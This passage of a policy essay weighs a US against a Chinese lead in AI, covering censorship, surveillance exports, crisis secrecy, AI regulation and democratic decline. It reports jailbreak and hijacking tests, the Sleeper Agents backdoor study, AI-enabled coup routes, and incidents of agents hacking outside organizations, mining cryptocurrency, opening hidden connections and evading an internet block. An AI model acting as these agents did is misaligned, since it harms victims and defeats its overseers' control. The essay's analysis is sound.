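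In one of those tests, researchers showed an Alibaba model a photograph of a protest against human rights abuses in Xinjiang, and it described people "holding signs with incorrect statements", according to Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). Older censors would have deleted the picture, leaving a gap that readers might notice, but a model can give readers a false description instead. Chinese rules encourage this. A new national standard requires developers to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal or undesirable", and to test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions.

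AI now does much of the online censorship in China, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller companies. The government is also pushing courts to use AI to recommend judgments and sentences, and prisons use it to monitor inmates. But companies still need human censors for political and cultural judgment, and Ryan and colleagues found more than 100 advertisements for these jobs. The researchers expect further advances in AI to reduce that need. If they are right, better models would automate work that weaker models cannot do, which is one of the few ways frontier progress would clearly matter for repression inside China.

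Commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan badly because companies have little reason to invest in these languages, so the Chinese government is paying for models that can monitor what people write and say in them. A law on "ethnic unity" that took effect in mid-2026 adds to the demand by requiring online platforms to delete and report content that undermines such unity. But Lopez, in *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law*, found that the models he tested would still write hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. He concludes that AI cannot yet do all the policing that the law demands. His paper is a student essay based on a modest test, and it provides more evidence about commercial products than about the systems the security services use.

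Mei (2026) writes in the RAND report *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* that Xi Jinping has centralized authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that carries it out. AI platforms help Beijing get around this problem by giving it a better view of local events, but they also produce false alarms and create single points of failure. Local officials who no longer dare to refuse orders can still enter flattering data, so for now Chinese leaders depend on the honesty of the people they want AI to supervise.

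### How the tools spread abroad

Chinese companies sell surveillance technology widely. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, drawn mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

Among the hundred largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 surveillance AI deals with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with American ones, while the average mature democracy made 1.6 and 2.4. To check whether China simply sells more of everything to autocracies, the researchers compared these deals with its exports of other advanced technology. By this measure, an autocracy or weak democracy was about 22 percentage points more likely than a mature democracy to buy surveillance AI from China. The corresponding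 American figure was close to zero. American companies may be reluctant to announce sales to autocracies, but leaving the United States out of the comparison hardly changed the results for China.

Autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, and the quality of their political institutions tended to decline at the same time. Beraja and colleagues cautiously conclude that China may be exporting its surveillance state. The timing doesn't show that the technology caused the decline, because a government that is cracking down may buy cameras and rig elections for the same reason. The announcement of a "smart city" contract also doesn't show whether the buyer uses the technology to track dissidents or to monitor traffic.

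These exports are harmful, but they do not amount to Chinese domination of the buyers. A president who buys Chinese cameras to stay in power is using them for his own ends, and Beijing gains influence over him only if he comes to depend on its suppliers. China built up this trade while American laboratories led in most AI research, so an American lead in frontier models would not by itself stop it.

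The Chinese state also targets critics in other countries directly. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) summarizes a case that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. Between December 2025 and August 2026, people whom Anthropic suspected of working in line with the Chinese government used Anthropic's Claude models to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals in Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan organizations and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. American leadership in AI did not prevent this, since the operators used an American model. But Anthropic could detect the operation and cut it off, which no foreign company could do if the operators had an equally good Chinese model.

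A foreign company that builds on a free Chinese AI model may also adopt some of Beijing's censorship without meaning to. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that R1 evaded political subjects across languages and that models distilled from it did the same.

### Whether China would seek world dominance

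Scholars disagree about what China wants. In *The Long Game* (2021), Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argued that Beijing has for decades pursued a strategy to displace American leadership, first in Asia and then worldwide. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan studied Chinese leaders' speeches and official publications for *What Does China Want?* (2025) and concluded nearly the opposite, that the government is concerned mainly with its own survival, its longstanding territorial claims and its foreign trade.

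Neither account shows that China plans to conquer the world, and the disagreement between them is narrower than it looks. A country can displace American leadership without ruling anyone else, and even limited aims could lead to a terrible war over Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own.

However, a government's present aims are a poor guide to what it would do with a decisive advantage. States tend to pursue what they have some chance of getting, and a state that no longer feared retaliation might want more. This is true of any state, but it is more worrying when one man can change course without facing voters or independent courts. In 2018 China's legislature removed the limit on presidential terms, which allowed Xi to stay in office. His successor might have different ambitions, and people outside the party would have no say in choosing him. Uncertainty about future leaders is a better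 reason to fear Chinese dominance than any known plan.

A state would also have to turn a lead in AI models into power. Anthropic points out that Chinese military strategists expect AI to help them overtake the American armed forces, and that the Chinese military is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. Anthropic predicts that a regime could deploy a new capability within weeks. That is plausible for hacking software but less so for swarms, because the regime would first have to get the vehicles manufactured.

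China has the advantage in manufacturing, since its companies make most of the world's commercial drones. It might turn a lead in models into military power more easily than the United States could. But the United States has far more compute, so a Chinese laboratory with the best model would have fewer chips to run copies of it. The number of copies a country can run may matter as much as the model's quality, particularly if AI is doing the weapons research.

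Defenders can use the same systems. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. A country that got such a model first could still do serious damage, but wrecking another country's infrastructure would not give it control of that country. To impose its will on the United States, China would have to find and destroy American missile submarines or persuade Washington that it could. No public evidence shows that any AI system can locate those submarines reliably.

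China could therefore dominate the world through AI, but only if three uncertain conditions were all met. Its lead in AI would have to last long enough for its factories and armed forces to use it, the resulting advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, and a Chinese leader would have to decide to exploit that advantage. Much more capable AI could make the first two conditions easier to meet, but the third would still be a political decision.

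### What a future under the Communist Party might be like

Many people who fear that the Communist Party would gain a decisive and lasting advantage imagine today's repression spread over the whole world. Others make a more unusual case for preferring an American lead, accepting that life under such a regime might be fairly good for most people. They judge the future by the welfare of everyone who will ever live, perhaps including conscious software.

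On this view, the party might repress people less once it was secure. Governments police opinions because they fear losing power, and a government that could stop any violent uprising with small drones would have less reason to care what people said. Central planning might also work better. Planners have failed because they could not process as much information as markets do. Superintelligent AI might be able to, and would probably avoid disasters such as the Great Leap Forward, Mao's forced industrialization program, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

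The argument's treatment of minorities is more troubling. Under it, persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans would count for little in the total, because the party would have assimilated them or left them out of a vast future population. Most people would reject this way of counting. Anyone who values diversity, democracy or rights for their own sake will think this future much worse.

Even the hope that rulers secure in power would be milder is doubtful. The Kim family has governed North Korea since 1948 without becoming tolerant. Free speech is also worth less if nothing people say can change how they are governed.

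The reason for still preferring an American lead is moral progress. Over recent centuries, people have come to take more account of the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. Future changes may be as important and as hard to foresee. As in Aschenbrenner's argument for democracy, the fear is that leaders with permanent power would lock in their own values. The world might then be comfortable but never nearly as good as it could have been. If civilization lasts for millions of years and spreads beyond Earth, that loss could be greater than all the harm the party has done so far.

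This is an objection to a system of government, not to Chinese culture. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's heritage, and it holds competitive elections and in 2019 became the first place in Asia to legalize same-sex marriage. China also has its own tradition of moral innovation. In the fifth century BC, the philosopher Mozi argued for equal concern for everyone.

Critics reply that open societies also preserve terrible ideas. Many Westerners believe that some people deserve eternal punishment, and advanced AI might let a group act on that belief. AI might also end Western pluralism. If AI did most of the work, its owners could become powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Communities might break away and live under their own rules, some of them cruel. Or every company and public agency might run copies of the same AI with the same values, which would leave little real diversity under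 any form of government. Some people who take these dangers seriously rate an American and a Chinese future about equally, or even slightly prefer the Chinese one.

The critics are right that China's future should be compared with the United States as advanced AI would leave it, rather than as it is today. This makes the American future less attractive, but it does not improve the Chinese one. Americans would start with elections, rival centers of power and the freedom to criticize, though they might lose them. People under a dominant Communist Party would have to win all of these from rulers who no longer needed their cooperation. This is a good reason to prefer an American lead, but it does not settle how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting to keep one.

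## Whether authoritarian states are more careless with dangerous technology

If authoritarian states handle dangerous technology worse than democracies do, that is a reason to want them behind in AI even if they don't want to dominate anyone. Historical evidence supports the claim that they do, but most of it concerns what officials do after something has gone wrong. The evidence from AI laboratories is more mixed.

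### Why bad news travels slowly

Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state who directs the Hoover Institution, expects mistakes with AI wherever people develop it. In Stanford Engineering's podcast interview *The future of emerging technologies*, she says she "would rather have those mistakes take place in a democracy", where Congress would hold hearings and journalists would investigate. She says China would hide a failure and lie about it, as it did with COVID-19. This is one of her reasons for wanting light regulation.

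Her view rests on how information moves through a government. An engineer or a doctor usually notices a fault first, and word of it has to reach somebody with the power to stop the work. In an authoritarian state, an official's career depends on his superiors, who may punish him for the failure or for embarrassing them, so he has good reason to play the fault down. His superiors have the same reason to play it down to theirs. Officials in a democracy face the same temptation, but a newspaper, a lawsuit or an opposition party may expose the problem anyway, and an official who expects that has more reason to report it early.

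Bill Drexel, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has applied this reasoning to China. He and his colleague Hannah Kelley wrote in Foreign Affairs (2023) that Beijing's hurry to make progress had invited disaster before. CNAS (2024) described an "outsized likelihood" that an AI catastrophe would begin in China, citing the Communist Party's push to speed up AI, its censorship and its record of mismanaging crises. In CNAS (2025), Drexel added the country's record in genetic research and reproductive control. But the Chinese government controlled births on purpose, so that policy is evidence that it abuses power, not that it is careless.

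Every large country has had disasters, so it is more useful to compare similar failures under authoritarian and democratic governments. In August 1975, the Banqiao dam in central China collapsed in a typhoon, along with dozens of smaller dams. The floods killed at least 26,000 people, and the government kept the death toll secret for decades. In June 1976, the Teton Dam in Idaho gave way while it was filling for the first time, and 11 people died. An independent panel published its findings within a year, and in 1978 Congress passed a law to pay for repairs at other federal dams. The typhoon was far worse than anything the Teton Dam faced, so the two governments' responses are a better basis for comparison than the death tolls.

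Rice's conclusion about regulation does not follow from her argument. Hearings and newspaper investigations come after a mistake, which is good enough for a dam but may be too late for an AI system that people can no longer stop. Journalists and members of Congress also cannot investigate what they never hear about, and much of what happens inside an AI company is never known outside it. Her reasoning is therefore a good argument for requiring companies to report accidents, which is a form of regulation.

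### Chernobyl and the first weeks of COVID-19

The type of reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had a dangerous fault. Its control rods had graphite ends, which could speed up the nuclear reaction for a few seconds as the rods entered the core to shut the reactor down. Engineers had seen this effect at a plant in Lithuania in 1983. The designers knew about the fault but had not fixed it, and the operators at Chernobyl did not understand how serious it was. During a test on April 26, 1986, they pressed the emergency shutdown button and the reactor exploded. Soviet officials first put most of the blame on the operators. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency accepted that account in 1986 and corrected it in 1992.

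The authorities evacuated the town of Pripyat about 36 hours after the explosion at Chernobyl. They told the Soviet public nothing until the evening of April 28, after a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the fallout. For days, children in the region drank milk that contained radioactive iodine, though the authorities could easily have warned people promptly. By 2005 doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people who were under 18 at the time of the accident, and the milk probably caused a large share of them.

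The American reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 began in a similar way. A valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and an engineer at the manufacturer had written memos about the danger, but his warning never reached Pennsylvania. The American response was more open. The public heard about the accident the same day, and a presidential commission published a critical report within seven months. But it was the reactor's strong containment building, rather than this openness, that kept the radiation in. American regulators required that kind of building, and Chernobyl lacked one.

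In Wuhan, too, officials suppressed the first warnings. On December 30, 2019, an eye doctor named Li Wenliang told colleagues in a private chat group about patients with an illness resembling SARS, which had spread from China in 2002 and 2003. Police reprimanded him on January 3. The same day, the national health commission told laboratories not to publish findings about the virus without permission. Several laboratories already had its genetic sequence, but none was made public until January 11, when a team in Shanghai released one without approval. Officials confirmed on January 20 that the virus was spreading between people and closed off the city three days later, after about 5 million people had left.

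Shengjie Lai and colleagues at the University of Southampton estimated that China would have had 66 percent fewer COVID-19 cases by the end of February if it had acted one week earlier, and 95 percent fewer if it had acted three weeks earlier. The one-week estimate is a fairer measure of the harm done by the silence, because acting three weeks earlier would have meant responding in the first days of January, before anyone could have known much about the virus.

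After hiding the SARS outbreak, China built a computer system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing, so that local officials could not withhold the reports. But the government had not changed what happened to people who brought bad news, and when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, local health officials told hospitals to report to them first.

The American response to COVID-19 was more open but not much more careful. The government's first test kits were faulty, and the country lost most of February before it could test widely. That month President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded interview that the virus was deadly, and in March he said that he liked to play it down. Woodward published both remarks in September. More than 350,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in 2020, while China reported fewer than 5,000 deaths. Even if the true Chinese figure was several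 times higher, the United States did much worse that year.

These cases are good evidence that authoritarian governments hide accidents more often and for longer, but weaker evidence that they have more accidents. Japan was a democracy with a free press when the Fukushima reactors melted down in 2011, and its parliament's inquiry called the disaster man-made, blaming collusion between the operator and its regulators.

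### A state that can stop a company overnight

If an AI company were about to do something disastrous and the Chinese government knew it, it could stop the company faster than the US government could. Once the Chinese leadership had decided to act on COVID-19, it locked down a city of 11 million people within hours and nearly ended the outbreak in two months. The Soviet Union evacuated Pripyat in an afternoon, using more than a thousand buses. China can move just as abruptly against companies. In November 2020, regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. It would have been the largest share offering in history. An American regulator who tried this would face a legal challenge and would probably have to defend the decision in court.

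The same government can also persist in a mistake for years. China kept up its strict lockdowns until December 2022, long after vaccines were available, and then abandoned them within weeks, before it had vaccinated enough of its oldest citizens. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle estimated that about 1.9 million more adults than usual died over the next two months. The government had reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals for the first five weeks. Few people in China could safely criticize the policy in public, so the leadership was under little pressure to plan a way to end it.

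Chinese officials reacted quickly to an early problem with AI agents. In early 2026 OpenClaw, free software for running agents, spread rapidly and turned out to have serious security weaknesses. People forwarded one warning more than 100,000 times on the messaging app WeChat, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organization Concordia AI. The national cybersecurity center then wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, and the main standards body drafted a guide to installing and removing the software safely.

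An authoritarian state can coerce companies more easily than software. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out that such a state cannot threaten an AI agent into confessing or obeying, and concludes that AI will make authoritarian regimes less secure in the long run. The state could still cut the power to a data center at home, but not to one abroad, and leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model after Beijing closes the company that made it.

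### What Chinese AI rules cover

China demands more of AI companies before release than American federal law does. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. The technical requirements name 31 risks, most of which concern political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and personal rights. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) ranks no Chinese company in its top three, but it praises several practices that Chinese rules require, including labels on AI-generated content and incident reports.

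The registration rules do little about loss of control. They exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory could run a powerful agent internally without registering it. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes an instruction that providers "pay close attention" to long-term risks, but the requirements contained no test for these risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) examines how Beijing could extend its existing rules to require companies to test for dangerous capabilities. Chinese laboratories acknowledged such testing but had not adopted it systematically.

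In April 2026, China's industry ministry and nine other bodies told universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they begin, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A company's own committee is a weak check on it, but no American federal rule requires even that.

Developers appear to put their effort into what the regulator checks. The US standards agency, NIST, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. If the Chinese government tested for loss of control as seriously as for political content, Chinese laboratories would probably take that risk seriously too.

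China's government has started to talk about the risks of AI. In September 2025 the internet regulator backed a safety framework with a scheme for grading AI risks. The framework was not binding, but Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, thought it might preview later standards. Xi Jinping spoke publicly of losing control of AI in July 2026, his first known mention of the danger, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford. The experts were unsure whether China's leaders worry about AI that pursues aims of its own, since "control" in Chinese policy often means political control or cybersecurity. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. These signs suggest only lukewarm concern, but the American president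 has called the same danger a hoax.

### How the laboratories compare

The best-known comparison of Chinese and American models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing office inside NIST. In September 2025, its staff made plainly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of the requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent is working on. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow them.

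CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, and the commerce secretary used its findings to announce that "American AI dominates". That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but they are more than a year old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports mixed results for a newer model from another Beijing company. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and no public hijacking attack succeeded against it. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did. Its safeguards seem to detect malicious wording better than they detect dangerous tasks.

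*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing institutes, found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, and the best American models got much further on average.

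Part of the gap between the countries comes from comparing open models with closed ones. When CAISI tested safeguards, it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as any user can, while the American models had their companies' filters switched on. Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its refusals altogether, however robust they were at release. Publishing the weights of a model that is good at hacking may be careless, because nobody can take them back. But it also gives defenders a strong tool, and some American companies publish weights too.

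Chinese companies have also begun to change what they release. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* contrasted American laboratories that were delaying models over security risks with Chinese ones that were going ahead with theirs. Z.ai claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, and presented its new GLM-5.3 as a benefit to defenders. Within weeks, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages. In October it reported that Moonshot had restricted Kimi's use for hacking.

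American companies do publish more than Chinese ones. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Five American developers have published something more informative, a full account of how they test their models and what they would do with a bad result. Yet Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these frameworks "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. The institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, judges companies strictly. Still, outsiders can check American companies mainly against promises that the companies wrote and can rewrite themselves.

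### What refusal rates leave out

A refusal test measures protection against misuse, not against loss of control. A model could refuse every request for a weapon and still deceive its developers or break out of a test to reach its goal. Testers have to look for such behavior by watching what a model does over long tasks, when it has no sign that anyone is checking, or when it could succeed by cheating.

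Concordia AI measures misuse and loss of control separately. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes how it tracks models from 15 leading American and Chinese developers for risks of hacking, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of control. In May 2026 the organization announced that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. If so, a Chinese model that catches up at refusing harmful requests has not necessarily become safer against loss of control, the danger that matters most for a catastrophe. The same applies to an American model that gets better at refusing.

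OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though American models had been better at refusing harmful requests, and OpenAI's were among those that had looked far safer than DeepSeek's a year before. This doesn't mean that American laboratories are more careless, because they run more capable agents in larger numbers, and weaker agents are less able to break into anything. Chinese laboratories may also have kept incidents quiet.

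Researchers working with Alibaba reported at the end of 2025 that their agent, ROME, had used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency during training and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Nobody had told it to do either. One voluntary disclosure can't establish how often others stay silent, but it counts against the assumption that a Chinese laboratory would always cover up such a failure.

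### How the public learned of the American incidents

The attack on Hugging Face took place from July 11 to 13, 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not learn until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It published that report on August 26, six weeks after the attack, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published theirs the same day. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI was not hiding anything for the first week, because it did not yet know what its agents had done.

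On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations*, 2026). The tests went back to April, at least three months before the disclosure. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Later that month OpenAI said that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, 2026). OpenAI reported a September 20 incident faster, within five days. An agent in training had gotten past a block on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot.

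The news accounts describe no leak or court order that prompted these disclosures. California's SB 53 probably did not require most of them, because it makes companies report a loss of control mainly when someone is hurt or killed, and the reports go to a state office, not to the public. Public pressure may have mattered more, since Anthropic came forward two weeks after Hugging Face did. The formal oversight that Rice relies on started later. In September, Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, confirmed that it was investigating the industry.

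If Hugging Face had been Chinese, the government would probably have learned of the attack sooner, but the public might never have known. Rules in force since November 2025 require most Chinese network operators to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the authorities within four hours. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, software that companies use worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it. Hugging Face could announce the attack without anyone's permission, which is the clearest American advantage in the episode.

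That advantage depended on the agents breaking into somebody else's computers. If they had done the damage inside OpenAI, no outside victim could have raised the alarm, and the public would have relied on the company to notice and disclose it. A law requiring developers to report such incidents within a few days, including those in training and internal tests, would make the American system much better at correcting its errors.

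## Whether the United States would be a responsible steward

Whether the United States would be the better steward of advanced AI depends on who would govern the country, and under what limits, once its leaders had AI powerful enough to dominate other states. Those leaders could use the same AI to weaken the elections, courts and free press that now restrain them.

### What the democracy indices show

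V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, publishes one of the best-known measures of democracy. It surveys panels of country experts, usually five or more per question, and combines their answers with a statistical model that adjusts for differences in how harshly they grade. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers both elections and the limits on a government between elections. The United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, which put it 51st among 179 countries. No other country's score fell half as far that year. According to Democracy Without Borders, V-Dem also reclassified the United States from "liberal democracy" to "electoral democracy" and put it back at its 1965 level.

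Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, found a much smaller decline. Its analysts score 25 questions from 0 to 4, and outside advisers and staff then agree on the result. In its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), the United States lost three points and scored 81 out of 100. The country is still rated "Free", but The Standard's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* reports that this is its lowest score in ratings that go back to 1972, and the same as South Africa's.

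Both indices depend on expert judgment, and critics suspect that experts have become gloomier. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective signs, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little democratic decline worldwide. V-Dem's researchers replied that they found no such drift in their experts' scoring, and that simple counts miss the ways modern leaders weaken democracy. V-Dem's method also magnifies some changes. It partly multiplies the score for elections by the score for limits on government, so a fall in both produces a larger fall in the total. Results differ greatly by method. According to figures that Pew Research Center collected, the American score fell in 2025 by 24 percent on V-Dem's index, 4 percent on Freedom House's and 3 percent on the Economist Intelligence Unit's. All three indicate that American democracy got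 worse, but they give little idea of how much.

V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes a rapid concentration of power in the presidency, while elections remained "largely unaffected" for the time being. For AI, weaker limits on the presidency are the most worrying kind of democratic decline, because the president commands the armed forces and the agencies that would use advanced AI. But voters can still remove the people in power. The president's party lost heavily in the midterms of November 2026, which V-Dem has yet to score.

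### How AI could help a leader seize power

A president who wanted to stay in office illegally would, like a dictator, need the cooperation of people who can refuse orders. In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organization Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how AI that is better than the top human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could remove that need, even in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

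"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. An institution might replace its staff with AI systems that obey whoever is in charge, so that nobody is left to object. Someone might secretly train a model to serve him while it appears to serve everyone. Or a few people might keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to plan against opponents who have nothing comparable.

The idea of a secret loyalty has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. A response to a simple trigger is much easier to build into a model than a lasting plan to help somebody take over a country, but the experiment shows that a hidden instruction can survive safety training. A model with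 such an instruction might pass it on if it later helped to train its successors.

In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Tom Davidson described three routes to a takeover. In a military coup, the plotters would turn existing armed forces against the government, which would be easier once robots and drones did much of the fighting. They could instead build their own force, perhaps starting with a private company's robot factories, though that would take time and be hard to hide. In the third and most gradual route, an elected leader would use AI to dismantle the checks on his power, for example by replacing independent officials with software that follows his orders. This route needs the least new technology, since Hugo Chávez, elected in 1998, weakened Venezuela's courts and legislature without any AI.

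*AI-enabled coups* analyzes what might happen and does not show that anyone is planning such a takeover. The plotters, like a dictator, would also need AI that reliably obeys them. Safety research that makes AI more obedient would therefore reduce the danger of losing control of it, but would make a coup easier unless developers also trained the systems to refuse illegal orders.

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to write and enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. They want governments to publish principles limiting their own use of advanced AI, supervise the companies more closely and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted model could not control them all. Most of these measures would take little time, so the fear of falling behind China is a weak reason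 to refuse them. Sharing the best systems is harder, because every additional user gives foreign spies another opportunity.

A coup would be more likely if one American project were far ahead of all the others, because its leaders would have abilities that neither Congress nor a rival company could match. A long American lead over China would not by itself create this danger, but a single secret national project would, and some people favor one as the surest way to beat China.

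### The companies as possible usurpers

Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) includes his own industry among the dangers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he admitted it was "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to say so. AI companies control large data centers, know better than anyone how to use their models, and reach many millions of people every day. Nobody elected these companies, and they could influence their users' opinions long before they had any physical force.

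At present a company's staff can restrain its leaders. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used the company's AI to analyze drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but had to take him back within five days because nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave. The employees had more power than the board in that dispute, though they used it to protect him. In both cases they had influence because the company could not run without them. If AI systems take over most of the research, employees will lose that influence, leaving mainly investors and whatever rules the government enforces to restrain company leaders.

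### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

Amodei also proposed a rule that democracies should use AI for defense except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He ruled out mass surveillance and propaganda aimed at a country's own citizens. He was less categorical about autonomous weapons, but worried that there could be too few "fingers on the button", meaning people who could refuse to take part.

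By then Anthropic was arguing with its largest military customer about two of these uses. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

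On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk or compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. In its March 26 ruling on a temporary injunction, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that the government had never before applied that label to an American company.

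The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the country fights, and that a private company should have no veto over them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the justification, feared that Anthropic might change Claude's behavior and cause an operation to fail. He cited an exchange, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation. According to press reports in the court record, this was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces remarks from November in which Michael said that military suppliers make weapons, so software that they may not use for weapons is of little use to them. In *AFPI Responds to Federal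 Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on similar grounds, writing that a supplier may criticize the government or decline its business but should not keep control over lawful military uses of something the armed forces rely on.

Anthropic thought that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human supervision, an objection that might not apply to better models. It objected to mass surveillance because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For example, federal agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into a detailed account of almost anyone's life. Allowing "all lawful uses" would therefore allow a great deal of surveillance. As for sabotage, Anthropic said that it could not see the military's requests or alter a model after handing it over. Amodei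 repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

The two courts reached different results. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before he declared it a danger, and that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. She blocked the government-wide ban and the order for contractors to cut all ties with the company.

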